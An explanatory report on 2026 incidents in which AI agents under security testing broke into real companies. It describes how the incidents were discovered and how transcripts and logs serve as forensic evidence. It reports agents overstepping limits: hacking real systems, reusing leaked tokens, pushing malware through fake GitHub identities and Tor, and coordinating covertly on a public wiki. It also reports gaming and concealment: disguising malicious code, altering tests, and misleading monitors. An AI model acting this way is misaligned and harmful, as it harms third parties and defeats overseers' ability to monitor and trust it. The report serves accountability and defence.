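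Anthropic considers these actions much less severe than the four break-ins, and their effects seem to have been small. But using a software flaw to run commands on someone else's server without the owner's permission is still an intrusion. The number of "Anthropic's incidents" therefore depends on whether these actions are included.

### Irregular's test environments

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, built the environments involved in all four of Anthropic's break-ins. Anthropic attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies, which may mean that one side wanted it open. But Anthropic also calls it a misconfiguration, which suggests that everyone wanted the connection closed and someone set it up wrongly.

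An unnamed source in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* supports the second reading, saying that the sandbox had internet access to make the test realistic but that the companies had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* supports parts of both readings. The company writes that internet access was unintentional, but also that some tests need controlled access because real attackers use the internet. It plans to document each test's setup more clearly with its customers. Probably some of its environments had internet access by design, and nobody checked whether this was consistent with the models' prompts.

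The difference affects who would have noticed the scan. If both companies had treated the environment as sealed and watched its outgoing traffic, even the simplest alert would have caught a scan of 9,000 outside targets. If Irregular's staff considered some internet traffic normal, they could more easily have overlooked it.

Irregular gives the most detail about the test in which a fictional company shared its name with a real one. The model had to help a malicious employee get sensitive data out of a production database. Irregular usually checks that a fictional name is not in use, but the check missed the real domain because it was little known. The instructions gave the model the internal addresses where it should find the target. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement that the prompts set no limits, because telling a model where to look does not forbid it to look elsewhere.

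Irregular writes that its log monitoring missed the attacks partly because ordinary detection tools also flag the hacking a test is meant to produce, a problem that also affects OpenAI's filters. The real attacks were also rare, occurring in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. Someone who read 100 randomly chosen transcripts would have less than a 1% chance of finding one.

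This is a good explanation of why staff did not find the attacks by reading commands, but it is less convincing for network logs. A password-guessing attack on a practice server looks much like one on a real server, but the servers have different addresses, and Irregular knew which addresses belonged to its own simulation. Anthropic acknowledges that either company could have reviewed the network logs more thoroughly.

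### One search exposed other developers' incidents

Anthropic told Irregular about its findings on 27 July. Two days later Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had done something similar. OpenAI (2026) announced on 4 August that a model had exploited a basic flaw in a real website whose domain matched the name of the fictional target, and had used credentials it found to operate the site. Here too, the models had been told in the prompt that they had no internet access. OpenAI says the affected parties have been told, but doesn't say which model it was, when the run took place or whether the website's owner had noticed.

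OpenAI had been investigating its own agents since 19 July, but it learned of this case from Irregular, the partner that had run the test. OpenAI's account of the effects relies on Irregular's investigation.

Meta confirmed a case on 5 August. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes Meta's statement that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given the Meta model internet access, and that the model "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service". The outlet The Information reported that the model had also altered the company's internal environment. Meta's statement does not cover whether the other company had noticed the intrusion.

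Google's cases dated from May but became public only on 18 September. Sabin (2026) reports in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Gemini guessed passwords to get into one company's system and used credentials from a public repository to get into two others. It stopped once it established that the companies were real. Irregular told Sabin that it had notified the relevant developers in late July. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) quotes Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, as saying that Google "ensured the three entities were made aware". That wording suggests but doesn't prove that at least some of the companies had not known about the intrusions.

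Irregular argues that all the later disclosures concern the issue that Anthropic had already disclosed, and that this issue arose from a single test scenario. A single scenario may well explain the other developers' cases, but it can't explain all of Anthropic's, because Anthropic states that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. All three involved the open connection, but only the Opus 4.7 incident began with the duplicated name.

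### The UK AI Security Institute's study

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found its incident through an alert. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a study meant to compare an existing cyber range (a simulated network on which people or agents practise attacks) with a new one. AISI tested seven models in 122 runs, of which 43 used Mythos 5 and 35 used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and turned off the developers' filters against hacking.

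In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took actions on the internet that AISI had not authorised. AISI counted 19 such actions between 25 and 28 July, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol in a single run. If each run used one model, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (3%).

In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on the code-sharing site GitHub. It submitted the code as a pull request, a proposed change that a project's maintainer can accept or refuse. It then created fake identities to pressure the maintainer. The agent used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, to get around some of GitHub's restrictions.

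On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged a test machine because it was sending data out through the Tor network. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the pull request. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, then reviewed them all using automated scans and expert readers.

The monitoring worked, but detection depended on the route the agent chose. AISI had no monitoring designed for the evaluation. By OpenAI's account, GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub token that another developer's agent had left in public, registered accounts with outside services, and made a server holding attack code reachable from the internet. Neither OpenAI nor AISI mentions Tor in connection with that run, so that run alone might not have raised an alert.

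People outside AISI noticed the malicious code too. A maintainer refused to approve it, and a member of the public who suspected it opened it in an isolated environment. A diagram from AISI's technical report, which Willison describes, shows that this person then warned publicly that the code was malware. The agent replied to the warning and had a second fake account vouch for the code, so it was still running. Since AISI stopped every run within an hour of its own alert, the public warning very probably came before that alert. But the people who discovered the malware could not tell that it came from a government test.

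AISI's rate of 8% of runs is roughly 2,000 times Anthropic's one in 23,500, but the two figures measure different things. Anthropic counted runs in which Claude broke into a real organisation. Most of AISI's 19 actions were failed attempts or steps such as opening an account. AISI had also opened the connection in all its runs, and some of its prompts wrongly led agents to think that the task had no permitted solution. Experts could also examine all 122 of AISI's runs in a way that nobody could examine Anthropic's 141,006.

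### Who noticed

| Case | How it came to light | Had the affected party noticed? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first three incidents | Search of past transcripts | No, at the two organisations Anthropic had reached by 30 July |
| Anthropic, January incident | Found while preparing an outside review | Unclear |
| OpenAI, Meta and Google tests at Irregular | Irregular's investigation, after Anthropic's search | Unclear |
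| AISI study | Alert about Tor traffic | Yes, a maintainer and a member of the public recognised the malicious code |
| OpenAI agents on a German wiki | Outside researchers | Yes, moderators deleted pages |

The wiki in the last row is DseWiki, a little-used programming site that anyone can edit. *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents used it as a message board for about two months and made more than 15,000 edits. Moderators began deleting the pages in June, and one agent posted a way for the others to find a backup page. The outside researchers identified the source of the edits from the account names, about half of which referred to OpenAI. The case shows that a site's owner can see strange activity for weeks without learning who is behind it, although editing an open wiki is not in itself an intrusion.

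In the cases where outsiders noticed, the agents were acting in public, on sites where people or software routinely check what others submit. Among the cases where agents got into private systems, Hugging Face is the only organisation known to have noticed by itself. This may partly reflect gaps in the sources, which don't say how several victims found out. But private intrusions can also be expected to go unnoticed more often, because nobody has to review a login with a valid password the way a project's maintainer has to review a pull request before accepting it.

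### What a search of old transcripts can find

In a day or two, Anthropic found intrusions that monitoring had missed for months, mainly because it had complete records and a specific question. With full transcripts, the searcher doesn't have to piece the agent's actions together from several logs. Because nobody needs an answer within minutes, a model can also spend much longer on each suspicious run than a live monitor could, and the developer can search again with a better question.

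Before the Hugging Face incident, someone reviewing a hacking test would mostly have wanted to know whether the agent had solved the task. After it, reviewers knew to ask whether the agent had ever contacted a machine outside the test. That is much easier to check, and it does not require judging whether an attack looks malicious.

Victims can search in the same way if they have kept their logs. After agents were found on public wikis, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, examined its own sites. Willison quotes its finding that OpenAI's agents had edited its wikis, sent heavy traffic and tried but failed to exploit a note-taking tool. The edits to Wikipedia's practice pages appear to have begun on 12 May, almost five months before the foundation reported them. An organisation that deletes its logs after 90 days could not have traced the edits back that far.

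### What it misses

A search can only cover the runs that someone has recorded, kept and included. If a developer deletes the transcripts of failed tests to save space, any break-in during those tests disappears from its records. Anthropic still had the transcript of its January incident, but had left it out of the first search. A testing company may also hold records that the developer never receives.

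Transcripts can also leave out effects on other people's systems. The Mythos 5 run ended when the session timed out, while the agent was preparing another malicious package. If a machine had installed the earlier package but blocked its outgoing connections, the agent would have received no data from that machine, which would not appear in the transcript. The download might still appear in PyPI's records or the machine's own logs. After searching transcripts, investigators therefore also have to question the affected organisations, one of which Anthropic could not immediately reach in July.

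Filters can also miss intrusions. In Anthropic's larger search, Claude never reviewed the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first stage filtered out. If one in 100 million of them contained a break-in, the search would have missed about five. A filter for public addresses is sensible, but it might not flag agents that exchange messages through folder names on an internal server, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

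The model that reviews the flagged transcripts can also make mistakes. In a test by Anthropic, new monitors that read an agent's chain of thought missed the Mythos 5 incident because the agent's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Claude did identify that incident in the large search, so this weakness doesn't affect every method equally. But it is a particular problem when searching for unknown cases, because the reviewer may accept an agent's excuses for its actions.

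### Why the count is a lower bound

An intrusion is counted publicly only if a record of it survives, someone searches that record, the search flags it, a reviewer recognises it, and the developer or someone else discloses it. Suppose that a developer includes 90% of its runs in a search, the filter flags 95% of the intrusions among them, and the reviewer recognises 80% of those. The search would find 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.8 ≈ 68% of all intrusions, so four discoveries would suggest that about six had occurred. These percentages are invented, and nobody has published real ones.

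The share is zero for a developer that has never searched, and its record looks the same as that of a developer that searched carefully and found nothing. AISI was still auditing its past evaluations when it published its report. The searches described here don't cover criminals who run open-weight models.

Companies do not always disclose the cases they know about, which reduces the public count further. Google knew about its three cases in July but did not consider them worth announcing, and confirmed them only after The Wall Street Journal asked. OpenAI confirmed the wiki incident only after Reuters reported it. Nolan quotes Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, as saying that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover such events. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to its AI Office,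 but those reports are not necessarily public.

There may be fewer victims than disclosures. Irregular writes that models from several of its customers attacked the same real domain, so separate announcements by different developers can refer to the same company. The published figures also count different things. Anthropic counted four incidents across seven runs, while AISI counted 19 actions across ten. A sum of these figures would be too high or too low, depending on what it was meant to measure.

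## How far can an agent's own transcripts serve as evidence?

Anthropic found its break-ins by searching transcripts, but an investigator who finds a suspicious passage still has to decide how much of it to believe. The commands are usually the most reliable part of a transcript, and the agent's account of why it acted is the least.

### What a transcript adds to a log

A transcript can often show whether an intruder knew it had no permission, which a server's log cannot show even when it records the use of a stolen token. During the July attack on Hugging Face, one agent wrote that "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope". It then reasoned that its task was impossible and that other agents were taking part, so it should continue. Wijk and colleagues found similar passages in several runs, and none in which an agent concluded that the attack was an intended part of the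 test. They sampled only 10 to 30 transcripts for this, so they may have missed exceptions, but an honest misunderstanding is unlikely to explain the attack as a whole.

A transcript also ties an action to a particular run, so the developer can look up which model was running, its instructions and its task. OpenAI used this link to find a likely cause of the attack. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. Hugging Face could not have worked this out from its own logs, which did not show each agent's task.

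### What a transcript cannot prove

An agent's reasoning can be wrong about what is happening. On 13 July, while the defenders were shutting the agents out, one agent received an error message, guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait. An investigator who took that guess as fact would have wrongly recorded an outage.

The reasoning can also be incomplete. Wijk and colleagues searched for signs that agents were trying to hide from people rather than from automated checks, and found only a few weak ones. Yet one agent had described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as temporary network diagnostics, apparently to make it look harmless to anyone reading it. The absence of deceptive reasoning in a transcript is therefore only weak evidence that the agent was not deceiving anyone. The agents also seemed not to expect the test's scorer to read their reasoning, so they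 may have been more open than a model that had learned to expect it.

A tool's reported result can differ from its real effect. For example, an upload may succeed while the transcript shows an error, because the connection failed before the confirmation came back. Some effects also come after the transcript ends. One agent started a background program that posted a message about three and a half hours after the agent's transcript ended.

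A transcript also does not always show why an agent stopped. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including the most important coordinators of the attack. The investigators suspect that an outside process stopped them, but could not identify it.

Some agents also tried to alter their own records. Wijk and colleagues found small test alterations in about 7% of the transcripts, but OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors received.

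### The METR and Redwood Research investigation

Wijk and colleagues faced all these problems on a large scale. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the message board and 700 in the attack, using about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the board. The board's 1.2 million entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000 by their estimate.

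The two sides agreed on seven questions about the models and their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment and cooperation, and whether the test itself had contributed. The questions didn't cover how far the break-in went, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how OpenAI handled its own investigation, so the report can't confirm OpenAI's account of the damage or of its response.

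The agreed period began on 26 June, but the investigators saw only one transcript from before 6 July. This may be why Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a later start date. The investigators also could not test whether the research model behind most of the attack would behave differently with other instructions, because OpenAI had restricted access to it and they could not run it.

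Readers of the published report see less than the investigators did. OpenAI allowed the investigators to print 30 excerpts of raw reasoning, out of more than 100 in their private version, and they had to paraphrase the rest. They also write that they did not want to discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

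#### How complete were the records?

On the first visit, OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more. The investigators suspected that much was missing, and a test confirmed it. OpenAI took about 300 messages that were clearly about attacking Hugging Face and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them, but found the agents behind only about a quarter of the messages. A report based on those transcripts alone would have missed most of the attack. Even after the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' cooperation had been.

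OpenAI then supplied a much larger set for the third visit, and the investigators repeated the test with 100 random messages. They traced 93 to the exact step at which an agent wrote them and six more to a likely agent, but could not match the last one. They conclude that the agents in their set were responsible for "well over 95%" of the activity on the board. One failure in a sample of 100 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 5%, so the sample alone supports a slightly weaker claim.

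The test could also miss an agent that attacked Hugging Face without using the main message board. OpenAI chose the larger set by searching for runs that had used that board, and the sampled messages came from it too. The earlier transcripts reduce this problem because OpenAI had selected them by signs of the intrusion itself.

Many transcripts also had gaps. When an agent's container reset, the record of its recent work disappeared, but the messages it had posted stayed on the board. One agent found messages of its own that it did not remember sending. Allowing for such gaps, the investigators estimate that they had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

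#### When did each action happen?

The transcripts gave approximate times for the start and end of each run, but none for individual actions. The investigators found places where an agent had happened to see the time, for example in a reply from a website, and estimated the times in between from the number of steps. To test this method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds of the known time, and 99.8% were within five minutes.

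These time estimates are accurate enough to describe how an attack developed over several days, but not to match a transcript with a server log by time alone, since an investigator may need to separate events a few seconds apart. The worst estimate was about nine hours off, and the test favoured stretches of transcript with many known times.

#### How far could people check the AI's work?

Many of the transcripts ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. A person would need roughly 250 hours to read a transcript of five million tokens. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation.

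These agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only some of them. They found that one agent had left much of the data out of a draft chart and another had invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One described the disguised change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious. A second agent, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern because other agents had approved the change.

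The investigators could check their time estimates much better than their judgements about motive. They asked OpenAI for the correct times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes. They had no correct answers for motive to compare their judgements with. In a sample of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined, the analysis found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' attempts. It classed the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or attempts for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to inspect these labels carefully. Their conclusion that the agents mainly wanted to learn about the scorer is probably right, but many agents clearly had both motives.

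### What makes a record reliable

The investigation shows which properties a forensic record should have. The right-hand column gives the corresponding problem in OpenAI's case.

| Property | What it lets an investigator rule out | The problem at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Kept outside the agent's reach | The intruder changed the record | Agents had gained administrator rights over the server that held the message board before OpenAI copied it |
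| Complete | An important action is missing | The transcripts lacked nearly a tenth of the agents' activity on the board |
| Synchronised in time | Events happened in a different order | Individual actions had no timestamps |
| Tied to a distinct identity for each run | A different agent was responsible | Many workloads shared one login |
| Tamper-evident | Someone edited an entry later | The investigators had to rely largely on OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted |

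Until early July, many of OpenAI's research workloads used the same login for Artifactory, the package service. If 200 agents share a login and each sends one request every ten seconds, the service receives 20 requests a second under one account name. A log that records times to the nearest second would then leave about 20 possible senders for any suspicious request. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) notes that a network address can help attribute an incident but may not reliably identify a particular agent.

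The shared login also limits what responders can do. If they cancel it, every agent loses access to software packages, including those working normally. If each run had its own credential, responders could cancel it to stop only that run.

Without an official identity for each agent, the investigators often had to rely on names the agents had made up. They first took "PHASEONE" for a stage of a project and learned only on the third visit that it was an agent's name. Two agents with the same task had used it. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had begun to sign their messages with cryptographic keys, which lets a reader check that a message came from the key's holder. But they had signed only 429 messages, under 1% of the total.

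### How a hash chain works

A hash chain makes later changes to a log visible. It uses a hash function, which turns data of any length into a number of fixed length. Each entry's hash depends on the event and on the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i − 1), event i)

Here h(i) is the hash of entry i, H is the hash function, and h(0) is an agreed starting value. In the example below, h(0) is 0 and software has turned the text of each event into a number. The hash function is deliberately simple: it multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the event's number and keeps the last three digits.

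| Entry | Event | Event's number | Original hash | Hash after someone alters entry 2 |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| 1 | Agent opens a dataset | 407 | 0 + 407 = **407** | **407** |
| 2 | Agent reads a storage key (altered to "reads a public file") | 431 (altered: 118) | 2,849 + 431 = 3,280, so **280** | 2,849 + 118 = 2,967, so **967** |
| 3 | Agent sends 48 KB to an outside site | 502 | 1,960 + 502 = 2,462, so **462** | 6,769 + 502 = 7,271, so **271** |

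The alteration changes the hash of entry 2 and of every entry after it. Anyone who wrote down the original final hash, 462, can recalculate the chain, get 271 and know that someone has changed the log. A forger could easily find a false event that gives the same three-digit hash. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, whose output has about 78 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

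A hash chain does not stop an intruder who controls the whole log. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) points out that such an intruder can delete the log or replace it with a new chain in which every hash is correct. The intruder can also remove the last few entries without breaking the chain. The usual defence, called anchoring, is to send the latest hash regularly to a separate service. An intruder can still rewrite entries added since the last anchor, so *AuthGuard-R* suggests anchoring after every privileged action where the risk is high.

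Who runs the separate service also matters. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) observes that an append-only log kept by the same organisation may reveal tampering, but outsiders still have to trust that organisation. If OpenAI had sent its hashes to an outside body in early July, Wijk and colleagues could have checked for themselves that nobody had changed the transcripts since then.

Even a perfect anchor does not guarantee that a log entry is true. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes such a system and states that once an intruder has taken over the machine that writes the log, the chain protects earlier entries, but new ones may be false.

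### Why a verified log can still be incomplete

A hash chain also cannot reveal an event that nobody recorded. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical company whose agent sends emails. The agent's log is signed and chained, every hash is correct, and it lists three emails to outside addresses. The company's mail gateway, which all such email must pass through, shows four. The agent may have sent the fourth without logging it, or a person may have used the same account, and the agent's log is not enough to determine which.

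Zhao and colleagues prove a general version of this point. If an agent sends an unapproved email and leaves it out of its log, the log is identical to one from an agent that sent only approved emails. Nobody can tell the two cases apart by reading the log, however well hashes protect it, so an investigator needs a second record that the agent does not write. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment with 28 omissions and fabrications in logs that agent software kept about itself. A hash chain exposed none of them, while a log kept outside the software exposed all 28.

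Disproving a claim about an agent is therefore easier than proving it. One unapproved email disproves "a person approves every external email", provided that the log of approvals is complete. To prove the claim, the company needs an independent record of every email. Similarly, one line in a transcript can show that an agent tried to enter a system, but many transcripts without such a line do not rule out an attempt.

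Wijk and colleagues had a second record for part of their work, because the package service stored the messages and a different OpenAI system stored the transcripts. This made their test with 100 messages possible. For the agents' effects on Hugging Face, the second record was Hugging Face's own logs.

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Zhao and colleagues note that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them.

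### Identifiers that outsiders can see

A separate login for each run helps the developer but not a victim, who may not know which developer to ask. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* proposes giving agents IDs that other parties can read, so that a victim has information to guide its response and can direct measures at the agent causing harm. It also warns that people could steal an ID, or use it to target a particular agent and its user. An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged it too early to tell whether such schemes would be effective or practical.

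Newer proposals describe in more detail what an identifier should contain. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes that each agent have a unique, permanent identifier and a named person accountable for it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates unique identifiers from partial ones, which only narrow down the possibilities. A model's name is a partial identifier, since "GPT-5.6 Sol" would have matched a vast number of harmless runs in July.

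An identifier works best for agents whose operators are willing to be identified. The July agents logged in with other people's tokens, and a criminal would leave the identifier out. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that does not need the agent's cooperation. An authorised investigator puts a distinctive string, such as an invented reference number, where the agent will read it, and notes the time. If the agent runs on a model hosted by an AI company, the string becomes part of the text sent to that model. The company then searches its logs from around that time for the string to find the session and the account.

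Chocron and colleagues report near-perfect detection with simple strings when the operator isn't trying to evade detection. A careful operator could remove or reword odd strings before the model sees them. To counter this, the researchers also hide the signal in the meaning of the text, using details the agent needs for its task, so that removing those details makes the agent less effective.

Hugging Face could have tried this in July by leaving such a string in a file that the agents were likely to open. It would have had to ask several AI companies to search, because it did not know whose model it was facing. OpenAI would also have had to include its internal evaluations, which a search of customer accounts might well leave out. The method cannot trace an open-weight model running on the intruder's own machines.

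### Costs in storage and privacy

The hash chain itself adds little storage or delay. In tests mostly on simulated work, Bindschaedler and colleagues found that their recorder added 512 bytes and about 48 microseconds per event. At that rate, it would add about 9 megabytes for the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered. Anchoring 100,000 events on a public blockchain, a ledger that many independent computers copy, cost $2.30.

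Keeping the content is more expensive. A transcript of five million tokens takes up roughly 20 megabytes, so 1,300 would fit on an ordinary memory stick. But the 481 million transcripts in Anthropic's larger search would fill 481 terabytes even if they averaged only one megabyte each.

Privacy is probably the harder problem. A transcript contains whatever the agent read, which may include passwords, private documents and customers' data, and every extra copy gives attackers another chance to steal them. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their records, partly for privacy and partly because AI companies may forbid customers to log it. Their records would still show what an agent proposed and did, but not the reasons it gave.

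They also encrypt each event with its own key, so an organisation can open three events for an auditor and keep thousands of others closed. This works while the organisation cooperates, but if a court forces it to hand over the key from which it derives a group of event keys, the auditor can read every event in that group.

Identifiers raise a similar conflict, because a permanent public ID could let anyone follow a person's agent from site to site. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) argues that a victim needs a reliable way to reach the person legally responsible, but that it should be available only through due process.

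Deleting old content reduces the risk of a leak. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that erases the encrypted content of old entries but keeps their hashes, so an investigator can still verify the chain and see that each decision took place. But the investigator may need the erased content if an intrusion is discovered late. Anthropic found its January break-in more than six months afterwards. If it had erased the content by then, an investigator could have confirmed that the agent made certain requests and that the system allowed them, but could not have read what the agent sent.

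## Why are small organisations less able to detect and reconstruct an intrusion?

An investigator can only verify, join and decode records that someone has kept. Hugging Face and OpenAI both had security tools, large stores of records and money for outside experts. Most organisations are far smaller, and surveys suggest they keep fewer records and have fewer people who could read them.

### What counts as small

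The best figures by organisation size come from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), which covers 2,112 UK businesses questioned between August and December 2025. The survey classes businesses with 1 to 9 employees as micro, 10 to 49 as small, 50 to 249 as medium, and 250 or more as large.

The international reports are less precise about organisation size. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 confirmed data breaches, including 7,152 at small and medium-sized businesses, but its executive summary gives no headcount for that group. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) is based on a survey of 804 business leaders in 92 countries, according to BusinessGhana's *Cyber Enabled Fraud Is Now One of the Most Pervasive Global Threats*. The survey's main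 finding on size, according to Scoop's *New Report*, is that smaller organisations were twice as likely as large firms to report insufficient resilience. That comparison is too imprecise to match to the UK size bands. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) draws on investigations that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, carried out in 2025, and its headline figures combine clients of all sizes.

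Only the UK survey therefore allows a detailed comparison.

| UK businesses, 2025 | All | Medium | Large |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Use security monitoring tools or monitor user activity | 48% | 80% | 91% |
| Have a list of critical assets | 29% | 59% | 70% |
| Require a second proof of identity besides a password | 47% | 79% | 90% |
| Have a formal incident response plan | 25% | 57% | 76% |
| Have an external security provider | 48% | 70% | 42% |
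| Noticed a breach or attack in the past 12 months | 43% | 65% | 69% |

The "All" column is a reasonable guide to micro and small firms together, because small organisations make up the overwhelming majority of UK businesses and the researchers weighted the answers to match the real population, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026 technical report*. Only 155 large businesses took part, so their percentages could be several points too high or too low, but the gaps for monitoring and asset lists are much wider than that.

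The last row is hard to interpret. Large firms may attract more attacks or notice more of them, and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology suggests that smaller firms may be worse at identifying them. But most of these incidents were phishing, in which an attacker sends a fraudulent message to trick an employee. People can notice phishing by reading their email, without any logs. Only 3% of businesses reported a cyber crime other than phishing, so the row is weak evidence of which firms would notice an agent quietly using a stolen key.

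### Logs never switched on or soon deleted

Just over half of UK businesses neither use a security monitoring tool nor monitor what their users do, compared with 9% of large businesses. The 48% that do at least one of these may still have few records that would help an investigator. Only 32% of businesses use a security monitoring tool, and monitoring users could produce little more than a list of the websites staff visit. To reconstruct an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face, a firm would need host, identity and cloud control logs, which are more specialised.

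Firms also delete logs. Mandiant describes 90 days as the standard period for keeping them. That is long enough for most intrusions, since the median time from break-in to detection in its 2025 cases was 14 days. But intrusions that used BRICKSTORM, a hidden program for getting back into a system, lasted 393 days on average. With 90 days of logs, an investigator would see less than the last quarter of such an intrusion and could not find out how it began.

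The intrusions by AI agents in 2026 were much shorter, but some victims heard about them late. On 27 July, Anthropic sent notices about three intrusions that had happened in April or later. A company that kept logs for 90 days would by then have had records going back only to 28 April. If the intrusion had happened earlier that month, the company would have learned of it shortly after deleting the relevant logs.

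Missing logs can also make an intrusion look worse than it was. Mandiant warns that an organisation that cannot prove how far an intruder got may have to assume the intruder took everything and tell its customers so.

### Alerts that nobody reads at night

The UK survey went to whoever had most responsibility for security at each business. At small businesses this person was most often a general office manager (26%), another senior manager (18%) or the chief executive (14%), and very few had an IT job. At large businesses, 39% were IT directors, managers or technicians. An office manager is unlikely to be watching for alerts at night or at weekends, and might not know what an alert meant.

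Among small businesses, 64% use an external security provider, as do 44% of micro businesses. In interviews for the survey, organisations with small teams said it was a significant advantage to have round-the-clock access to a managed service provider, a company that runs other firms' IT. But the 64% probably includes firms whose provider is a local IT company that closes in the evening, so the share with night cover is probably lower.

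Leaving an overnight alert until morning has become riskier. In the cases Mandiant tracks where one criminal group breaks in and passes its access to another, the median time before the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. In 2022, someone who read a midnight alert at breakfast still had a fair chance of acting in time. The main reason for the change seems to be that the groups now arrange the hand-off in advance, but agents also shorten the later stages. The agent that Sysdig observed in May was copying a database about an hour after the first connection.

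A victim that misses the alert may eventually learn of the intrusion from someone else. In Mandiant's 2025 investigations, 52% of organisations first found evidence of the intrusion themselves, 34% were told by an outside party and 14% by the attacker. A post on longform.social gives median dwell times of nine days for intrusions that victims found and 25 days for those that outsiders reported. Part of that difference may be because well-hidden intruders stay longer and are also harder for victims to detect.

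Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, is the main type of attack in which the victim learns of the intrusion from the attacker. In 44% of Mandiant's ransomware cases, the attacker was the first to tell the victim. According to Smart Industry's *SMBs, manufacturers are the most vulnerable to cyberattacks, Verizon report finds*, 96% of the known ransomware victims in Verizon's data were small or medium-sized businesses.

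Verizon also attributes 100% of the breaches at these businesses to outsiders and 100% to financial motives, whereas insiders were behind 19% in healthcare. Some employees of small businesses very likely misused data that year too, but a small firm's breach probably enters the statistics mostly when a criminal demands money or publishes the stolen files. An agent that breaks in to find test answers does neither, so a small firm would lose one of its most likely ways of finding out.

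### No inventory of credentials

After an intrusion, a business has to replace every credential that the intruder could have read, because one forgotten credential may let the intruder back in. This is much easier with a list of which credentials exist, what they give access to and who uses them. The nearest measure in the UK survey is a list of critical assets, which 29% of businesses have. Some of those lists probably cover computers and data but leave out credentials, so the share of businesses with a usable list of credentials is likely to be lower.

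A firm of 30 people could probably list its own important keys in a day or two. The keys its suppliers hold are harder to track. Verizon found that third parties were involved in 55% of breaches at small and medium-sized businesses, compared with 48% of all breaches. It also found that third-party organisations took almost eight months to fix half of the weak passwords and badly set permissions in their cloud accounts. In the UK, 22% of small businesses had formally reviewed the risks from their immediate suppliers, compared with 48% of large businesses.

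Being small gives little protection against intruders who use any credentials they can find. The Cyber Readiness Institute's *2026 Verizon Cyber Report* quotes Verizon as saying that many attacks on small businesses are opportunistic and that 38% of the victims had compromised credentials. OpenAI's agents did something similar in July, when they tried tokens that people had left in public.

### No forensic staff

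Half of UK businesses told the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology that they try, or would try, to identify the source of an incident. Only 16% would use a response company approved by the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber security agency. Most of the rest would have to rely on their own staff, their usual IT supplier or an investigator they found during the emergency.

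Large businesses are much more likely than micro businesses to have a formal incident response plan (76% compared with 21%). These plans may not work, though, and some businesses haven't tested theirs. A small administration or real estate business said that its plan was in the staff handbook and that nobody had tested it. A large manufacturer hadn't tested its plan either, and the interviewee said that this "keeps me awake at night".

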